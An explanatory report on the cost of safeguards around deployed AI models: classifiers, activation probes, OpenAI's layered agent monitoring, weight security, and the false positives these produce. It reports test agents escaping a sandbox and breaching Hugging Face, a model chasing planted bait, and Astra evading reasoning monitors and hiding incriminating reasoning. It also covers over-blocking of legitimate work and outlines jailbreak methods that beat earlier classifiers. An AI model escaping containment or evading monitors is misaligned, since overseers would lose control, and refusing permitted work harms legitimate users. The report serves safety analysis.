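# Security systems around deployed AI models: what they cost and why companies adopt them slowly

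## What surrounds a deployed AI model, and what counts as its cost?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer artificial intelligence (AI) models through chat apps and through interfaces that let other firms build the models into their products. A company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users get around the refusals, and a model that works on its own can do harm that nobody asked for. Companies therefore surround the model with other systems. Some screen users' requests, some limit what the model can reach or check what it does, and some protect the model from theft. "Safeguard" is the general word for any such system outside the model's training.

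Safeguards require money, computing and time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened security on the systems where it trains and tests its models, after agents being tested broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Whether such costs make companies protect their models too late depends on which systems are included, which dangers they address and what counts as a cost.

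### One request, from login to review

A programmer might ask a model to find out why a company's web server crashes and fix the fault. The model would work as an agent, meaning it carries out the task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The job is harmless, though its first steps look much like those of a break-in.

The account check comes first and determines which safeguards apply to the user. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions from certain checks for organisations that have shown that they are genuine, have basic security and have followed the usage rules. An account check can also make safeguards stricter. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk.

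Next, an input classifier labels the request as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models. The company describes which uses are prohibited, borderline and harmless, generates artificial examples of all three, and trains the classifiers on them. When they launched in May 2025, these classifiers covered only biological weapons, so the request about the web server would have passed.

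An activation probe can check a model's answer while the model is producing it. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a long series of internal numbers, called activations. The probe is a very small classifier that multiplies these numbers by learned factors and adds the results to get a harm score. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the paper's design, which Anthropic built, a high score sends the exchange to a larger classifier instead of blocking the user, and the two scores together determine the decision. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore uses a little extra computation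 but doesn't cause a refusal, so the company can make the probe very sensitive.

Tool permissions determine whether the agent may run a command on the server. OpenAI's automatic check, auto-review, can deny an action. If a permission turns out to be wrong, the sandbox, a closed computing environment, limits what the agent's programs can reach. OpenAI has designed the network controls in its research systems so that one compromised component does not by itself give access to the internet.

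An output classifier then checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. Checking the question and answer separately leaves a gap, which Cunningham and colleagues found by attacking Anthropic's earlier system. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question across harmless-looking program code, and the input classifier missed it. Others had the model use innocent names for chemicals, which the output classifier missed because it checked only the answer. Anthropic's later "exchange classifier" merges the two layers by checking the answer together with the question. It roughly halved the rate at which hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities, though the first version needed 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers.

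Monitoring continues after the model's answer has been sent. Since no customer is waiting, Anthropic can use slower and better classifiers, but they find a harmful exchange too late to stop it. OpenAI also monitors agents while they work on a task. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring extends to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, with tools. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can halt the task.

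Human review is the last step. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff with limited access to user data assess flagged accounts in context. In OpenAI's own research systems, automated investigators follow up on what the probes flag, and the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

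### Three dangers

These layers guard against different threats. Users may misuse the model, for instance to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The model may act outside its instructions even though the user means no harm, which researchers call misalignment. Or a thief may copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and run the model elsewhere.

Company policies make similar distinctions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' published policies on which safeguards they will have in place at each level of model capability. All twelve cover misuse of the deployed model, and eleven cover security for the weights, which METR counts as a separate element. Only some, including those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list misalignment or loss of control as a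 separate danger.

A layer built against one danger may do little against another, because each danger starts in a different place. An input classifier looks for harmful requests, so it can't catch a model that oversteps while carrying out a legitimate one. OpenAI tested for this kind of overstepping by telling GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) inside a simulated test environment, and placing bait in the surrounding systems. With production safeguards off, Sol went after the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Better training accounts for the difference, and screening the user would not have helped.

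Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other machines, without the company's classifiers or monitors. Anthropic gives this as its reason for concentrating security on the weights. It requires a second person to approve each employee's access to the weights, which lasts for a limited period. This makes a stolen password less useful to a thief, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from using a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals and the classifiers.

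Some layers protect against both deliberate misuse and faults in training. A sandbox, for example, confines an agent whichever of these caused it to misbehave. But where safeguards are applied matters as much as how they are designed. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents were running in an internal evaluation. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that check its written reasoning when testers told it to try.

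The common scale for security against theft comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which in 2024 defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can withstand. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or pick targets by opportunity. SL3 is meant for organised cybercrime and for insiders such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which is a weaker claim than the "likely" used for lower levels. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and warns that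 strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. The scale is still in use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts it to the know-how behind models, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also from 2026, covers the top level.

### Five kinds of cost

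Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Classifiers and monitors need inference compute, the computing used to run a trained model, so they take up chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. The usual measure is overhead, which is the extra inference compute as a percentage of the compute used for the traffic the safeguard covers. OpenAI estimates an overhead of roughly 20% for monitoring its research workloads. Anthropic has cut the compute for its chat classifiers to a small fraction of what it was.

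Safeguards also block or flag some harmless requests and actions, which are called false positives. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt long-running agent tasks and work with no evident connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for a firm that uses the model through the programming interface, the task stops. The customer bears most of this cost, which affects the AI company's accounts only if the customer complains or leaves.

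Engineers and other staff are also part of the cost. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls to meet its AI Safety Level 3 standard, and at the time 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. It also pays outside researchers who report jailbreaks, and it aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of a report.

Delay may be the largest cost for a company racing its competitors, even though it involves no direct payment. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August 2026, and OpenAI says it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The cost of these delays includes delayed revenue and any ground lost to competitors, and outsiders can't estimate either with confidence.

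Customers also lose some privacy and convenience. To monitor use after the fact, the company has to keep records of what people wrote, and human reviewers read some of them. A biologist with a legitimate reason to ask about dangerous pathogens may first need their employer to pass a vetting process.

Some of these costs grow with traffic and some do not. If a company pays *F* once to build a safeguard and *v* to run it on each of *N* requests, the average cost per request is *F*/*N* + *v*. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to build and adds 20 cents to each request. The building cost comes to $10 per request over a million requests and one cent over a billion, while the 20 cents stay the same. A large company can therefore spread engineering costs that would burden a small one, but it needs a better design to lower the computing cost per request.

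Computing and blocked work belong mostly under *v*. The cost of investigating an incident belongs under *F*. For example, experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Staff costs fit neither term neatly, because salaries recur every year whatever the traffic, while the work of human reviewers rises with the number of flags. Even a one-time cost can recur when the model changes. A probe uses the activations of one particular model, so the next model needs a new one.

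### The claim in three steps

The argument that cost holds back AI security has three steps, and each can fail separately.

1. The systems are costly.
2. The cost makes companies invest late.
3. Because the investment comes late, the systems mature late.

RAND argued in 2024 that if AI capabilities grow rapidly, adequate security against theft will require investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", and that some of the measures may take years.

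A $15 million bill matters only in proportion to what a company earns and spends, so the first step should be judged on relative cost. A full set of safeguards would be evidence against the step if skilled attackers could not readily defeat it, it added a few per cent to the computing, and ordinary customers hardly noticed it. A single layer that adds little computing would not be enough, since it may address only one of the three dangers.

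The second step is harder to test, because companies can adopt safeguards late for reasons other than cost. They may underestimate a risk, or the technique may not exist yet. Cost would be a less likely cause if companies adopted cheap safeguards as late as expensive ones, or adopted expensive ones early. Anthropic did something like the latter in May 2025, when it switched on its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI's record is more ambiguous. Before the Hugging Face incident, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards it widened the coverage and accepted the computing bill. It may have limited the monitoring to save money, but OpenAI explains the choice by where it thought the risk lay, and misjudging the risk would have left the same gap.

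For the third step, a safeguard can reasonably be called mature if it covers all the traffic it should, holds up against skilled outside testers and seldom stops harmless work. Either of two findings would disprove the link between late funding and late maturity. Companies that start late might catch up within weeks, in which case a late start would matter only for harm done in the meantime. Or the systems might stay immature for years despite early and generous funding, because the engineering is slow. OpenAI's two-week pause is not a clear case of catching up quickly, because a significant number of research workloads were still waiting to move to the new security standard when the company announced the pause. SL5 may be a case of slow engineering, since it calls for equipment that still had to be developed when RAND wrote about it.

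## How much extra computing do safeguards need?

The extra computing depends on what a safeguard has to check. Anthropic's first classifiers to screen chats for help with weapons of mass destruction, built in 2025, added about 24% to the computing. Its January 2026 design adds about 1%. Monitoring AI agents takes far more computing than that newer design. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

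### Screening chats

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the first of these systems, called Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025. It paired an input classifier with an output classifier, both trained on examples based on a set of written rules, or "constitution". According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

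Anthropic measured the 0.38-point increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it comes to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The amount of extra computing follows more directly from the design. The number of operations a language model needs for each token grows with the size of the model, so a classifier a quarter the size of the model it protects adds about a quarter to the computing if it processes all the same text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the example of using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adds approximately 25%.

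In the January 2026 paper on the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues write that the computing and the refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the 2025 design. Their first change, the exchange classifier, raised the safeguard's computing by 50% because it used a model the size of Haiku to check the answers, while the older design had used a fairly small model.

Two further changes reduced the computing needed. The team first added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a larger classifier. They then replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which passes on about 5.5%. In the table, 100 represents the computing needed for the 2025 design.

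| Design | How it checks an exchange | Computing for the safeguard | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, as rebuilt for the comparison | Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Small classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 27.8 | 0.036% |
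| Final design | Activation probe first, larger classifier for what it flags | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cut in computing, compares the final design (3.5) with the exchange classifier (150), which used the most computing of the four designs. Compared with the 2025 design, the cut is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction comes from a newer classifier model rather than the new architecture. That model alone would have cut the exchange classifier's computing to about a third.

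Anthropic's own page puts the overhead at roughly 1% if the system is applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, while the paper gives only relative costs. The 1% figure fits the other numbers reasonably well, because 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. It does not carry over to Anthropic's cheaper models, because the same classifier adds a larger percentage to the computing of a smaller model.

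Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system labels requests without acting on the labels. Anthropic's page describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. If some of the refused queries were real attempts to get dangerous information, the rate for harmless ones is a little lower.

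Anthropic also presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The comparison in the table is less flattering and probably fairer: the rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The team accepted that in exchange for a large saving in computing and better resistance to attack. (What a refusal costs the user is a separate question.)

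Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final design and found one serious weakness, but no method that got the model to answer all of their assigned dangerous questions in detail.

### Why two stages cost less

The saving follows from a short formula. Let *s* be the overhead of the cheap check, *p* the share of traffic it passes on, and *b* the overhead the costly check would have if it ran on everything. Then:

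overhead = *s* + *p* × *b*

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the same formula. They count only harmless requests in *p* because they assume that harmful requests make up a negligible share of real traffic.

In a hypothetical system, a first check adds 0.5% to the computing needed and sends 5% of traffic to a second check, which would add 25% if it ran on all traffic. Together the checks add 0.5% + 5% × 25%, or 1.75%. Running the second check on everything would add about 14 times as much.

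In Anthropic's design with two classifiers in sequence, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about a tenth of the traffic. The total is therefore *b*/3 + *b*/10, or about 0.43*b*. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, so improving the large one would have saved little. Replacing the small classifier with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of the traffic, reduces the total to about 0.055*b*. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

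The method fails if the lighter check flags nearly everything, because *p* then approaches 100% and the company has to run both checks almost every time.

Two stages also give attackers a new target, because an exchange that gets past the small first classifier never reaches the second, which uses more computing. Anthropic's team therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Expert testers outside the company's bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks (methods that work across most questions in a field) for the two-classifier design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

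### How good a nearly free check can be

All of this relies on a first check that needs almost no computing and still catches most attacks. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several classifiers that could serve as this check. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. They tested them on kinds of attack that were partly new to the classifiers, including about 2,500 prompts that testers had used to get harmful answers from a Claude model.

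One candidate method reuses nearly all of the protected model's computation and retrains only the last layer as a classifier. It adds an assumed 4% or so to the model's computation and performed slightly better than a separate classifier that adds 25%. One activation probe adds an assumed 0.1% and performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 2%. The 4% and 0.1% figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the structure of its models confidential. Using either method as a first stage in front of a full-sized classifier cut the extra computation more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

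Details of the probe mattered a good deal. The simplest version averages the model's activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier, since a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average of a long harmless text. The probe that matched the 2% classifier scores every token and keeps a running average:

*average at token t* = 0.5 × *score at token t* + 0.5 × *average at token t − 1*

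The highest value that this average reaches becomes the score for the prompt, so a short dangerous passage can raise the alarm by itself.

The 2026 system has a harder task because its probe judges the answer while the model is still writing it. The training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared paragraph, which is wrong in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position in the text a weight that rises steeply with the probe's harm score there. The harmless opening then has almost no effect on training, but a confident false alarm has a large effect. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token doesn't set off the probe.

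With both changes, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe in a test on some 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises. That was almost as good as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. It also tended to make different mistakes, so averaging its score with a classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of two classifiers.

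In the paper's example, a probe for Gemma 3, a model whose weights Google has published, needs 377,000 operations per token. The 27-billion-parameter version of the model needs about 54 billion per token, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the model's computing. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would add about 15%.

Anthropic trained the classifiers behind these results only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the line between dangerous and ordinary questions is comparatively clear. Google DeepMind has built a similar system for cyberattacks, in which a probe runs first and a language model handles doubtful cases. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind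 tried. The review calls cyberattacks the more difficult field. A company that wants the same protection there may have to send more traffic to the check that needs more computing, which would raise its overhead above 1%.

The 2025 evidence also has a gap, because the test prompts came from people who were attacking a different system and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a probe could be weaker against someone who targets it directly, partly because it sits inside the model under attack. The 2026 tests partly address this concern, since the testers attacked the complete system, including the probe.

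### Why agents cost more to monitor

OpenAI monitors mainly for misalignment, such as an agent breaking out of its sandbox or cheating in an evaluation. When it published its 20% estimate in August 2026, it required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The estimate is an average, and OpenAI says the extra computing needed "varies substantially" between workloads.

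OpenAI had promised a fuller description, which it published on 29 October 2026 as *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four layers, numbered from 0 to 3, with people at the end. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, describe them as follows:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible even at the price of false alarms.
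- Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools.
- Layer 2 is itself an agent. It reconstructs what happened, can go through the agent's entire history, and can run code in a sandbox to examine the evidence.
- Layer 3, for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

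This approach extends the two-stage idea to more stages, each using more computing than the one before. It adds 20% to computing use, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's chat screening.

Part of the answer is that OpenAI deliberately lets much of the traffic skip the probes, which are the low-compute first stage. According to NDTV Profit, the largest reinforcement learning runs and all internal Codex traffic go straight to layer 1 because of the probes' sensitivity. For that traffic, *p* in the formula is 100%, so the probes save no computing.

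OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI explains that OpenAI is still working out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the random sample shows what they miss. If the probes flagged 5% of the traffic, the sample would almost double the share going to layer 1, to 9.75%. Unfamiliar misbehaviour is less of a problem for the chat classifiers, because Anthropic can define in advance what counts as help with a chemical weapon.

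Safeguards also need more computing when they have more text to process. A chat classifier may need to process a question and an answer of perhaps a thousand tokens. An agent's task can run to hundreds of steps. A step that looks harmless alone, such as reading a configuration file, can be part of a break-in, so the monitor needs the earlier steps to judge it.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that reads the record once, at the end, processes 100,000 tokens, but by then any harm is done. If the monitor rereads the whole record after each step, it processes 1,000 tokens after the first step, 2,000 after the second and so on, for a total of 5.05 million. Checking after every tenth step reduces this to 550,000 but leaves the agent unobserved for up to ten steps. Software can avoid some of the repeated work by storing intermediate results, which is also how Anthropic's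 exchange classifier keeps its computing needs manageable, but faster detection still takes more computing.

For OpenAI's largest training runs and for Codex, layer 1 checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checking this traffic at least every 30 minutes, which shortens the time in which an agent can misbehave unnoticed but should raise the computing bill.

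Finally, the monitor has to be capable enough to understand what the agent is doing. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI: How we monitor internal coding agents*, a participant who calls the monitoring team "we" argues for using mainly the most powerful models as monitors, and says that several different monitors check every task record. A strong monitor needs more computing than a chat classifier. If it is as large as the agent's model, going through all of the agent's work once takes roughly as many operations as the work itself.

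An overhead of 20% could therefore come from a monitor a fifth the size of the agent's model that checks everything once, or from a full-sized monitor that checks a fifth of the traffic.

### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI's 20% is measured against the inference compute being monitored, which is only part of the computing the company uses. Monitoring therefore increases the company's total computing by 20% times the share that is monitored. If that share were a hypothetical 30%, the increase would be 6%.

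The 20% also applies to only part of the computing in a monitored training run. In reinforcement learning, the model first attempts a task, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights based on the result. The 20% applies to the attempts, which are inference, but not to the weight adjustments.

Press reports have sometimes misstated this figure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first gives it correctly but then says that "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" goes to monitoring. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference and its monitors, the monitors would use 20 of every 120 units of computing, or a sixth.

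The share *m* was not public in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing it monitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said only that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter). Without *m*, nobody outside the company can convert the 20% into a sum of money or a number of chips.

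*m* has probably grown. According to Diario TI, by the end of October OpenAI monitored every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. It also monitored most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. Because of these capability thresholds, more of OpenAI's work comes under monitoring as the company moves to newer models. The total computing needed for monitoring can therefore rise even if the overhead stays at 20%.

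The overhead may also have changed. In August, OpenAI described probes that check every token and escalate suspicious activity. The October design lets important workloads skip the probes. The 20% estimate is for the August system, before the launch of Astra, so it is a weak guide to how much extra computing monitoring needs now.

### Who pays for it

When OpenAI announced the 20%, a spokesperson told the technology site The Register that the cost reflected internal research and that customers would not have to pay it, according to The Next Web. Just over two weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI says it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost".

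The two statements don't contradict each other, because the August assurance was about research and doesn't cover the monitoring of customers' own tasks. OpenAI decides how many training runs and evaluations to carry out, so it has some control over how much computing is needed to monitor them, whereas the computing needed to monitor outside use grows with every task that customers give to Astra.

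OpenAI describes the external system as parallel to the internal one. It has not claimed in either announcement that the external system's overhead is also 20%, but if it were, an agent task that needed $5 of computing would need another $1 for monitoring. OpenAI could include that dollar in the price of Astra or accept a smaller margin. Chat screening with a 1% overhead would add five cents to the same $5, which few companies would notice.

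### Can the cost of monitoring agents fall?

A later version of OpenAI's system may well need less extra computing. Anthropic took about a year to cut its extra computing from 23.7% to roughly 1%, and OpenAI already uses some of the same methods. OpenAI's August figure is also for a system it had expanded within weeks of a serious incident, when saving computing was very unlikely to be the priority.

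Better probes would help most. If OpenAI could trust them on its training runs and on Codex, it would no longer need to send all of that traffic to layer 1. In the invented example from earlier, a reliable check that used little computing cut the overhead from 25% to 1.75%, and the same arithmetic applies outside chat.

It is hard to know whether a probe is reliable. Anthropic could train and test its probes on thousands of examples of a known danger, but an agent's worst misbehaviour may be of a kind that nobody has yet recorded. A probe's performance on past cases is weak evidence that it would detect something new. Layer 1 depends on the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. If that continues, monitors will have to rely more on actions, network logs and reconstructions of events, which are handled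 by the layers that need more computing.

So far there is some evidence that the extra computing provides useful protection. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in with its current monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. In September the monitors also detected a real case within 15 minutes, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. A person began reviewing it three minutes later.

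## What do wrongly blocked requests cost?

Dangerous requests are so rare that even a classifier that wrongly refuses only one harmless request in 2,000 will mostly block people who meant no harm.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a company receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others.

- Harmful requests blocked: 95% × 1,000 = 950
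- Harmless requests blocked: 0.05% × 99,999,000 ≈ 50,000

About 98% of the blocks are mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the classifier would block about 380,000 harmless requests along with the same 950 harmful ones, and 99.75% of its blocks would be mistakes.

More generally, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

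share of blocks that are correct = *h* × *r* / (*h* × *r* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

Catching more of the harmful requests hardly changes the share of blocks that are wrong when *h* is this small. Even a classifier that caught all 1,000 would be wrong in 98% of its blocks. *f* would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for half of the blocks to be correct.

The traffic in this example is invented, but the two false-positive rates come from Anthropic's figures for its 2025 and 2026 chat classifiers. Anthropic measured the rates differently, so the drop from 380,000 to 50,000 illustrates the arithmetic but is a poor measure of progress.

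A classifier can be worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong. If each wrong block wasted a dollar's worth of someone's time, the 50,000 mistakes would cost about $53 per harmful request stopped, which is very little to pay for preventing even an occasional serious attack. But the mistakes fall mainly on a few groups of users, and some of those users lose far more than a dollar.

### Who gets blocked

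Security defenders can be wrongly blocked because an analyst who takes malware apart to see how it works asks many of the same questions as someone writing it. Biologists have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from.

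Wrongful blocks also affect people who leave agents to work unattended, because a long task gives the safeguards many chances to make a mistake. If a check wrongly stops 0.05% of steps, and the errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of 200 steps is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In practice the errors probably cluster, so most tasks would be interrupted less often than this and a few would stop repeatedly. An agent that stops an hour into an overnight job wastes the rest of the night. OpenAI's warning about interrupted tasks on Astra covers such cases. Notebookcheck reports that the company admits to more friction at launch than it wants and promises to tune the checks.

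OpenAI also says that Astra itself is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Both this claim and the warning can be true, because a better-trained model may refuse less often while the checks around it interrupt more often.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, along with Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic said at the time that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, and a session can contain many requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05%.

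*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, gives a rough measure of lost work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards. Mythos 5.1, again the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. If the safeguards account for the whole gap, they stopped the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have completed. Ordinary customers may lose more or less, depending on how much of their work resembles hacking.

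### Blocks that companies intend

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. An attacker who slightly outwits the classifier then gets answers only to requests in this "safety margin", not to the dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology it blocked almost all queries at launch.

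Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic suspended the models for all users because it could not check nationalities in real time. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

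According to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Accepting the extra false positives therefore seems to have added little direct protection, but it did help Anthropic get its model back on the market.

Some defenders argue that such blocks do harm. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, calls the time defenders lose a "safety penalty" that attackers avoid by using freely downloadable models with few restrictions. Its main example is the Hugging Face break-in. According to Talos, Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate the attack, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

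Talos has a stake in this question because Cisco sells security products and would benefit from less restricted models. It also doesn't say how often refusals occur or how many hours are lost to them. Talos still makes a serious argument that blocking a task does little to stop attackers who can get the same help from another model, and the Amazon episode partly supports it. The argument is weaker where the guarded model can do something that no open model can.

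Other defenders take refusals more calmly. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, engineer Jeff Crume treats safeguards as necessary for AI companies to stay in business, though he expects attackers to keep finding ways around them. IBM also has an interest in the matter. Like Cisco, it belongs to OpenAI's programme for less restricted models, so refusals may affect both companies less than they affect a hospital's two-person security team.

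### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to draw the line between allowed and forbidden requests more precisely. For Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic released the update on 7 August, about two months after launch, and in its tests the update cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. People asking about lab results or studying for an exam benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the classifier, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

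Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It instead released the model with broad blocking and left the careful engineering for later, so biologists had legitimate requests blocked in the meantime.

A company can also reduce false positives by changing what it forbids. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. This was partly because Anthropic now lets users find software vulnerabilities with the model, though not write exploits for them. The drop therefore reflects both better accuracy and a looser rule, and the looser rule could help some attackers as well as defenders.

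Another remedy is fallback, in which a weaker model answers the blocked request. Anthropic sends most such requests to one of its Opus models. How much the user loses depends on the work. On a test of using a computer for office work, Opus 5 scored 75.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%, so the user would hardly notice. On a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Fallback also requires a second model that is useful but not capable enough to be dangerous, and such a model becomes harder to find as older models improve.

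Trusted access deals with the users whom the classifiers block most often. If a company can establish that someone is a genuine defender, it can give that person a model with looser safeguards and leave the general ones strict. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. In November 2026, OpenAI listed these levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Where the model refuses less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Nowhere |
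| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | The Blue models, newer ones including Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialised cybersecurity models |

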